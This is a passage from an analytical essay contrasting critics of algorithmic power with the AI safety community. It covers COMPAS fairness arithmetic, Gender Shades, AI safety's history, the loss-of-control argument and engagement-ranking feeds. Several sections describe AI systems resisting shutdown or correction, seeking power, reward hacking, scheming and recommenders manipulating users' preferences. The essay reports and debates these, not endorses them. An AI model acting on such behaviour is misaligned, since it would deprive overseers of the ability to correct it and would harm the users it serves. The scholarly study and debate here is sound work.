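Critics objected that Zuboff had neglected the state. Lipartito (2021) notes that John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney had used the phrase "surveillance capitalism" before her, in an article that tied it to the military-industrial complex. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, finds it striking that Barack Obama approved of her book, given that he had presided over a major expansion of the National Security Agency's mass surveillance. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* adds that Zuboff pays little attention to prisons, borders and workplaces, where people have always had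 less choice about who watches them. She does name the emergency politics after 11 September as one reason Google escaped regulation, but this treats the state mainly as Google's protector, when it was also watching people for its own purposes.

Gandy had concentrated on companies too, and told Solove that if he were writing today he would look much more at what business and government do together. That seems right, since a private firm that sells risk scores to criminal courts, for example, fits neither a theory of advertising nor a theory of the police state.

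Zuboff's theory also leaves little room for the worries of AI safety. She writes that "the economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet". Like the net critics, someone who sees technology this way is unlikely to wonder whether it might escape control.

### Computer scientists join in

Gandy doubted that anyone could reform the panoptic sort, but he advised critical scholars to raise doubts and to talk to the engineers who were building it. Kate Crawford read his book as a graduate student in Australia. About twenty years after its publication, she and others set up organisations where critical scholars and engineers could talk.

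Danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft who studied young people's lives online, opened the Data & Society research institute in New York in 2014. That December, Solon Barocas, who had studied media and communication, and Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML) at the field's main conference, in Montreal. Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who was then at Google, held a symposium called AI Now in 2016 and turned it into an institute at New York University the next year. Technology companies helped pay for some of this work.

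AIES and FAccT first met in February 2018, AIES in New Orleans and FAccT, then called FAT*, in New York. AIES was broader, and its first programme included a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the dangers of an AI arms race. FAT* continued the work of the Montreal workshops on how learning systems pick up and reproduce discrimination. In a history of AI ethics that Public Seminar excerpted, the philosopher Peter Asaro gives the example of a program that sets salaries for new employees. If it learns from past salaries, it will offer women less than men, because employers used to do so.

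Asaro also describes a very different kind of AI ethics at Google. When Google negotiated to buy the AI company DeepMind in 2013, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board. Few details about the board had leaked by 2017, but they included the name of one member, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Asaro infers that the board was mainly concerned with AI beyond human control, and doubts that it would have discussed Google's use of personal data for advertising, which Zuboff was attacking at the time.

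### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

The dispute that did most to define the new field began in May 2016, when ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. American courts use this software to help estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, based the scores on 137 questions that defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. According to *Machine Bias*, the company would not disclose its exact calculations, so the reporters tested the results. They used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was arrested again within two years.

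Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that 61 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would reoffend did so, but only 20 per cent of those it predicted would commit violent crimes did. Its errors also differed by race. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had such a score, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, COMPAS had rated 47.7 per cent of white defendants low risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

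Northpointe replied that its scores were unbiased, since Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica answered that this was fairness from a judge's point of view, and that it looks very different to a defendant whom the software has wrongly marked as a future criminal.

Both sides had their figures roughly right. To see how that is possible, suppose a court scores 100 people in each of two groups. In group A 50 people will reoffend, and in group B 40 will, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 40%.

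| Group | Rating | People | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Share who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 75 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| A | Low | 25 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| B | High | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| B | Low | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The ratings are equally calibrated, which means that a rating carries the same risk in either group. A "high" rating means a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, and a "low" rating means 20 per cent. But among people who do not reoffend, 30 out of 50 in group A (60 per cent) have a high rating, compared with 20 out of 60 in group B (33 per cent). The rate is almost twice as high in group A, although the software applies the same standard to everyone. This happens because group A has a higher base rate of reoffending, which puts more of its members in the high band, and 40 per cent of the people in that band do not reoffend.

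The court could insist on equal error rates instead. For example, in each group, 40 per cent of the people who do not reoffend might get a high rating, and 20 per cent of those who do reoffend might get a low one. Group A would then have 60 people with high ratings, of whom 40 (67 per cent) reoffend, and Group B would have 56, of whom 32 (57 per cent) reoffend. The error rates are equal, but a judge would need to know the defendant's group to interpret a "high risk" rating, because the chance of reoffending it indicates differs between the groups.

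No cleverer program can avoid this. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *V* the share of high-rated people who reoffend, and *M* the share of reoffenders whom the software misses. In a group of *N* people, *p*(1 − *M*)*N* reoffenders get a high rating, and for each of them (1 − *V*)/*V* other people get one by mistake. Dividing those mistakes by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*)

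If two groups have the same *V* and *M* but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless everyone the software rates high reoffends or it rates no reoffender high. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this result in 2016. At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version, in which the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Specialists in educational testing had found similar conflicts around 1970, while debating what would make a college entrance test fair.

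The theorem does not settle which kind of fairness a court should choose. It also takes the base rates as given, and in Broward County these came from arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, part of the difference between the groups' base rates reflects policing. This was Clarke's first reason for expecting bias, and the software could be perfectly calibrated to the arrest records and still be biased in this way.

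ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the newsroom had included too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 per cent to 45.1 per cent. This distorted the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended, the kind of figure Northpointe relied on. It hardly affected ProPublica's main finding, which was about false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

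### Gender Shades

The second founding result came from "Gender Shades", a paper presented at the first FAT* conference. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guessed a person's gender from a photograph.

Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at the photographs researchers normally used for such tests. In two standard collections, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker skin and still score very well. They assembled a new set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and classified each person's skin type on a scale dermatologists use. Then they counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned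 men.

Overall, all three programs were right between 88 and 94 per cent of the time. But for women with darker skin, Microsoft's program was wrong 20.8 per cent of the time, Face++ 34.5 per cent and IBM's 34.7 per cent. For men with lighter skin, no program was wrong more than 0.8 per cent of the time. Looking at race or gender alone would have hidden how badly the programs did on Black women.

Browne had already criticised biometric systems for "prototypical whiteness", her term for the habit of designing technology around white bodies as the standard. Lentin (2017) takes up the phrase in *black sousveillance against prototypical whiteness thinking with simone browne*. "Gender Shades" provided quantitative evidence for Browne's criticism. The study tested only how well systems guessed gender, and it allowed for only two genders, though people often cite it as evidence about facial recognition,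 which matches a face to a name.

These error rates are too old to describe what AI can do in 2026. The COMPAS scores are more than twelve years old, and Buolamwini and Gebru tested the face programs in spring 2017. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering to guess gender from faces.

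### What measurement changed

Numbers gave the critics evidence that Clarke had lacked in 1993. ProPublica never saw Northpointe's formula, but it needed only the scores and the arrest records. It also published its data, which allowed others to find the mistake. Downey now uses the file, which has 53 columns of data on 7,214 defendants, to teach statistics in *Predicting Crime*. An essay on the panoptic sort is much harder to check. Companies also find an essay easier to ignore than a published error rate with their name beside it, as the quick improvements after "Gender Shades" suggest. Legislators can use such numbers too. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish how often the tools select applicants of each sex and race.

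But a classifier's error rates are only a small part of what Gandy and Lyon meant by power. A court could equalise the false positive rates in the invented example by giving high ratings to more harmless people in group B. This would help nobody in group A, and the court would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed. Gandy wrote in 1993 that the panoptic sort "can serve no purpose other than that for which it was designed", which he took to be control. Someone who believes this will not want a better-calibrated COMPAS. More accurate face analysis is likewise of doubtful benefit to people whom the police already watch too closely.

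An audit can also miss harm if it compares the wrong groups. Buolamwini and Gebru could compare women and men with darker and lighter skin because they knew which categories to look for. Gandy also worried about groups that exist only inside the software, such as customers whom a company's model classifies as unprofitable. Their members do not know they have been grouped, so they cannot organise or complain, and nobody will think to compare their error rates.

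Surveillance scholars were not against measurement. Gandy told Solove that he wanted public agencies to assess algorithms routinely for fairness, reliability and bias. He also wanted the law to address what purposes the data should serve at all, and hoped that those who used it would have to show that they were reducing inequality. An auditor can make such assessments with a spreadsheet of scores and outcomes, which helps explain why FAccT's computer scientists made faster progress on them than on his other aims.

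The same method kept these researchers away from the questions of AI safety. An audit like ProPublica's needs a product already in use and a record of what happened to the people it assessed. Neither exists yet for the machines that worry AI safety researchers, which would be more capable than any built so far.

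## Where did the AI safety community come from?

The people who worried about such machines had to begin with an argument, because they had no product to audit and no record of victims. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Good thought this would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under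 control.

Five years earlier, Wiener had worried that people would understand their machines too late. Good gave a reason the delay might keep growing. But he put the problem of control in a proviso, and the people who took up his idea in the 1990s were at first much more interested in the intelligence explosion.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The safety community, like nettime, grew out of a mailing list. The Extropians, the futurists whom Barbrook and Cameron had called a cult, ran one that attracted people interested in nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a subscriber, lists Drexler, Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson among the big names of the time. It also mentions a young man called Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that most people cannot think coherently about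 technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they are used to. He started a separate list, SL4, for ideas at Shock Level 4, the most shocking. Its main subject was AGI, and members argued whether it would be safe or dangerous by default.

Yudkowsky never attended college. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* describes his writing as having "the arrogance of the autodidact", though the interviewer meant this partly as praise. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list. The institute's original purpose was to hasten the "singularity", the moment when machines would overtake human intelligence. According to LittleSis, a database of organisations and their backers, it has focused on the risks since 2005.

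Yudkowsky himself had changed his mind earlier. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls believing that the singularity would be too intelligent for anyone to corrupt or lose. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of building "Friendly AI", his name for AI that would be good for people, but he did not really believe that anyone could fail at it. In late 2002 he looked again at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and worked out what they would have done. He concluded that his plan had amounted to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head. He stopped and admitted that he was not ready to write code, and he lost status among people who wanted to build AGI as a result.

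Yudkowsky kept most of his Extropian beliefs. He still thought machines could far surpass people, perhaps soon, but he no longer expected this to go well unless somebody worked out in advance how to make sure it did. Critics who had already dismissed the singularity as a religion would have had little reason to notice the change.

In the comments on the essay, readers argued about what to do next. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, thought it risky to solve friendliness first. He wrote that a researcher without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss important things, and would take so long that someone else would build the machine first. Another reader replied that going faster is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Yudkowsky, who had heard Legg's argument before, suspected that AGI researchers found it much easier to imagine losing a race than killing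 everybody by mistake.

### Oxford, LessWrong and "Concrete Problems"

Nick Bostrom, who had also posted on the Extropians' list, brought these ideas into academia. In a 2003 paper he imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied existential risks until the university closed it in 2024.

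Yudkowsky and Hanson meanwhile wrote for a blog called Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the foundation of a new forum, LessWrong. Its regulars, who call themselves rationalists, study the errors people make in reasoning and try to make fewer of them. This interest in reasoning was connected with AI from the start. According to the memoir, the subscribers to SL4 had become convinced that AGI was dangerous and that they were too stupid to help. Yudkowsky once got so frustrated with the memoir's writer, who could not do some basic probability, that he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

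Many rationalists moved to Berkeley and shared houses there. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and effective altruism, in the memoir's phrase, "started to eat AI safety".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Comments on Aaronson's *Book Review* (2019), which is about a journalist's book on the rationalists, mention the influence of *Superintelligence* on people such as Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Aaronson had known Hanson and Yudkowsky for more than a decade but kept his distance from the community. He disliked its "cultier aspects" and thought worrying about paperclip machines was a distraction from climate change. By 2019 he had moved much closer, partly because deep learning had progressed and research papers had appeared with problems he could imagine working on. He was also drawn in by his admiration for the rationalist blogger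 Scott Alexander and by an online quarrel over feminism, which he felt had shown him who his friends were.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues, did the most to supply such problems. It illustrates five of them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster (a negative side effect), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision about what to throw away, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new ways of mopping (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). A computer scientist could work on any of these problems without believing in superintelligence, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards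 Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the paper as the point at which the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky became a technical agenda.

The paper also defined its subject broadly, as harmful and unintended behaviour caused by poor design in real AI systems. By that definition, a facial analysis program that fails on Black women is a safety problem. But in *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were only about catastrophes future systems might cause, and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They want the field to follow the broad definition.

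Amodei later led research at OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic. Safety teams inside companies have since become the most visible part of the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the major American universities it tracks. The old disagreement between Legg and Yudkowsky persists. A post in *aog's Shortform* on influential groups within the field puts MIRI and LessWrong in a cluster that wants to pause or stop AI development, and Anthropic in another that works on practical safety techniques.

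### The argument for loss of control

Both clusters rely on an argument that Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro developed between 2008 and 2014. In outline it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal.
2. For most final goals, it helps a system to keep running, to keep its goal unchanged and to gain resources.
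3. The goals that developers specify, or that a system acquires in training, miss part of what people want.
4. So a capable enough system may pursue something its developers do not want, and it will then have a reason to resist when they try to correct it or switch it off.

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. The second is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates by saying that nobody can fetch the coffee if they are dead. The argument does not require the machine to be hostile. Aaronson quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the AI does not hate you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

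Wiener's bottle factory illustrates the third premise, and experiments have added real cases. In one, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

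The most damaging objection, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), concerns how much the second premise has to prove. Power may well help agents with many different goals, but it doesn't follow that they will seek it, let alone seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on showing that agents would sacrifice humanity for power, and its defenders have mostly shown only that power is useful.

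Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but argues that it can be too minor to worry about, as with a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He thinks the tomato and key cases are weak evidence about more capable systems, which understand instructions far better. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

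This last piece of evidence is weak because the answer shows only that GPT-4o could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it. Believers in the orthogonality thesis have always accepted that an intelligent machine would understand morality, but they doubt that this understanding will make it act morally, especially in the middle of a long task when nobody is asking it about right and wrong.

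Thorstad's argument about the mathematics is stronger. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to show that most agents will avoid being switched off. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room and settle into one of nine states there. It values all ten outcomes differently, and an observer has no idea which it likes best. One in ten possible agents likes switching off best, so the other nine stay on. Turner's proof is much more general, but it also works by shuffling the values among the outcomes and counting how often each option leads to the best one.

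We can replace the off switch with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room still has nine, then by the same count, 90 out of 99 possible agents go to Dreamland. Anyone who trusts the count must conclude that the danger is easy to remove. One could reply that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but that means giving up the count as evidence that agents will avoid the off switch.

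Thorstad also argues that we should not treat an agent's values as a random draw. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing can help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Listing more crimes does not make the person more likely to commit one, because people don't get their values at random from their upbringing. Training an AI is also an imperfect process, but not a random one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also criticizes the convergence argument, finding that it needs substantial extra assumptions before it applies to situations where an agent's acts would lead to catastrophe.

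In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) had already replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He drops most of the assumptions in theorems like Turner's and supposes only that the agent picks the option with the best expected result by its own standards. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power in this sense as less, and on some definitions is strictly more likely to.

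But Tarsney also proves that many options cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. An agent that likes every outcome except one will choose the first option, because it can rule that outcome out, while the second would leave a one in six chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, because it gives that outcome a chance of one half instead of one third. So nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

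The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every agent of Tarsney's kind will want such power unless trying to get it has serious downsides or the agent already expects to get most of what it wants. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world where many people and machines keep each other in check. His defence therefore matters most if something like Good's intelligence explosion happens. In a 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky had argued that a single AI might quickly overtake the rest of the world, and Hanson had disagreed.

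Tarsney admits that he has not shown that alignment is hard or that real systems will have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's point about training still holds. Much now depends on the third premise, which concerns how badly training can go wrong in very capable systems. Experiments are more likely to settle that question than theorems about arbitrary agents.

Thorstad and the safety researchers also disagree about who has to prove what. He thinks an argument that gets so much attention from governments should be correspondingly strong. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) wants the people who call a system safe to supply the evidence, and compares this with commercial aviation, where the target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Both can be right, because a gap in the argument for catastrophe may be a good reason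 not to move money from global health to AI and still be a poor reason to release a system that nobody knows how to correct.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Few of these ideas began in journals. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the safety community comes to accept them. They describe an epistemic culture, the shared practices by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they examined four areas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed had earlier worked as a researcher at AI Now, so the study is partly an account of the safety community by critics of algorithmic power.

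Forums and career advice bring people into the AI safety community. Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, and decides to make a career of reducing risks from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she goes to the community's forums to read papers about making such models safer. By then, her moral outlook, her profession and the research she trusts have all come from the same network.

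The AI safety community uses forecasting to express its beliefs as probabilities, and it takes these seriously enough to have offered prizes for changing them. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed the probabilities it assigned to three propositions. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces them. Two were that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 and by 2100. The third was that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential because it had lost control of AGI systems.

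The Future Fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. The following year Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, ran a similar contest, which received 135 entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000 prize to the organisers of a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Both funders deserve some credit for paying strangers to change their minds, but the contests rewarded entries for influencing the funder's views, which is a different standard from persuading a sceptical outsider.

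The research papers have a related weakness. Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie did all the coding himself, but he still calculates that such checks are unlikely to appear in more than about 28 per cent of papers.

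Ahmed's study gives outsiders good reasons to check the community's claims, but it can't show whether those claims are true. Thorstad's paper is more useful for that because it examines the argument itself. Other critics focus instead on the origins of the community's ideas. *Whose Safety?* (2026), for example, repeats the thesis that these ideas descend from eugenics.

The critics were also dissatisfied with mainstream computer science. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, the editors of the *First Monday* issue, who complained that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can publish in the field. Safety researchers had long felt unwelcome there for other reasons and had set up their own places to publish.

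### Outside the university

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* is a friendly critic's account of the harm that insularity has done. (The publication's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.) Many safety researchers live in London or around San Francisco, where they share offices, friends and partners with their funders and the companies they are supposed to check. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, even researchers with jobs in alignment must first win the trust of existing members.

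Transformer reports some effects on the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming" AI with the work on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their signs. These researchers want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

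Insiders say universities rejected them first, and this is largely true of the early years. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay told him that AI researchers ignored him because his method was "misguided to the point of silliness". There was also little to experiment on. Interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by arguing that no highly capable general models existed at the time.

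Rejection explains much less today. Safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

The complaint about peer review is that it takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in any other field. Reviewing in machine learning is also often bad, because overworked academics hand the job to chatbots. But these problems affect all of machine learning, where researchers commonly post a preprint immediately and also submit the paper to a conference. Slow reviewing is a good reason to publish early, but it doesn't justify never submitting the work for outside review.

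Researchers who want to study leading AI models from the inside often have to join the companies that own them. Transformer estimates that training such a model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department has. Some employees, though, report little more access than academics get. Researchers who join may lose some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who went through papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about the downsides. The move into companies also made independent checking harder.

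According to aog's post, a small community with a shared framework can develop ideas that seem strange to everyone else, which makes new discoveries more likely. The history of AI safety supports this, because people on mailing lists and blogs kept discussing how to control AI when hardly any academics would work on it. But people who share an assumption are less likely to notice when it is wrong. Eight of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field was too insular. Bo and colleagues find that the field has responded to such criticism by including more work on governance and on the wider systems in which AI operates.

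In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said they did not know how to write such papers, did not want to, and were too busy. They also said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Hardly any critics of algorithmic power worked with them, so by that reasoning the researchers had no need to write for these critics.

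## How would each side explain the same harmful system?

Both communities have nevertheless written about social media feeds. In December 2023, the US Senate held a forum on "doomsday scenarios" and collected statements from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the coffee example, and Janet Haven, the director of Data & Society. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) described feeds as an early case of machines pursuing a badly specified objective. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) used social media to argue that a system can serve its owner's goals well while harming society.

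### A feed that ranks by clicks

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains how feeds work. The software narrows the available posts to a few hundred, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts, and puts the likeliest at the top. Companies care more about whether the user will still open the app next year, but nobody can trace that back to a single post, whereas a click gives them feedback within seconds.

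Suppose a feed has room for only one of two posts. Post A explains how to claim a tax refund. Ten per cent of the people who see it click on it, and they are later glad they did. Post B is a video insulting the other political party. Fourteen per cent click on it, and they later regret it. (Real rates are much lower. Narayanan puts engagement below 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok.) The ranker is working properly when it shows B, because B gets more clicks.

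### The safety reading

A safety researcher would see clicks as a proxy objective. The designers presumably wanted to show people posts they would value, found that hard to measure, and counted clicks instead. *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post by the safety researcher Francis Rhys Ward, calls this a "specification problem". Russell calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

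The gap between clicks and value widens as the ranker improves. Suppose an early version often guesses wrong, and shows B to only 600 of the 1,000 people and A to the other 400. It collects 84 clicks on B and 40 on A, for a total of 124. After a year of engineering, it shows B to everyone and collects 140. The company will count this 13 per cent rise in clicks as progress, but regretted clicks have risen from 84 to 140 and valued clicks have fallen from 40 to zero.

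Russell thinks the ranker may change people's preferences as well as respond to them. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argues that the way to maximise clicks is to make users more predictable by changing their preferences. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict.

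Adding a post C to the example shows how this could increase clicks. Only 8 per cent of users click on C, but it makes users angrier, and after two days of seeing it they click on posts like B 20 per cent of the time instead of 14. Over ten days, a user who sees one post like B each day will click 1.4 times on average, while a user who sees C for two days and then posts like B for eight will click 1.76 times (0.16 plus 1.6). A ranker that maximises today's clicks will never choose C, but one that maximises clicks over ten days will, even though nobody told it to make users angry.

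*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, finds that recommender systems have an incentive to manipulate users when they optimise over long horizons. It proposes using past data to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would shift people's preferences. Designers could then penalise shifts outside a safe range, based for example on how preferences would drift without the system's influence. The researchers have tested this in simulations.

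Russell admits that feeds are very simple algorithms, and he worries more about people losing control of cleverer systems with equally bad objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. A feed built this way would treat a click as weak evidence of what the user wants. It would also have some reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misjudged their preferences.

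Russell (2022) himself points out a flaw in this remedy in *If We Succeed*. If people's preferences can change, a machine whose job is to satisfy them may alter them to make them easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda fit people to "existing power structures", a phrase that a critic of algorithmic power might also use.

### How much of this has anyone observed?

There is good evidence that what users engage with can differ from what they value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that put the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked.

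Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found much the same on X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they asked 715 users about 19 basic values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed. The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East that this happens because X gives replies, which are rare, much more weight than likes, and people often reply to posts they object to.

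Feeds can change people's political views too. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions, for example on the war in Ukraine. Switching away from it had no comparable effect.

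None of this shows that feeds change people in order to make them predictable. A feed would fill up with outrage even if it maximised only the next click, because outrage gets clicks immediately. Russell (2023) acknowledges in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that the claim rests on theoretical analysis and simulations, and blames the companies' secrecy for the lack of large-scale tests. Narayanan's figures also count somewhat against the claim, because an engagement rate below 1 per cent suggests that years of using feeds have not made people very predictable.

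### The critical reading

A critic would ask who the designers were working for. Somebody at a company that sells advertising chose clicks as the feed's goal, and the choice suited the company. Midas and the owner of Wiener's bottle factory suffered from their own wishes, but the owner of this feed gets richer while other people are harmed.

Clicks are a poor proxy for what users value but may be an excellent proxy for revenue, so it isn't obvious that anyone specified the wrong objective. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several meanings of "alignment" and note that a recommender can do what its designers want and still be misaligned with social values such as truthfulness.

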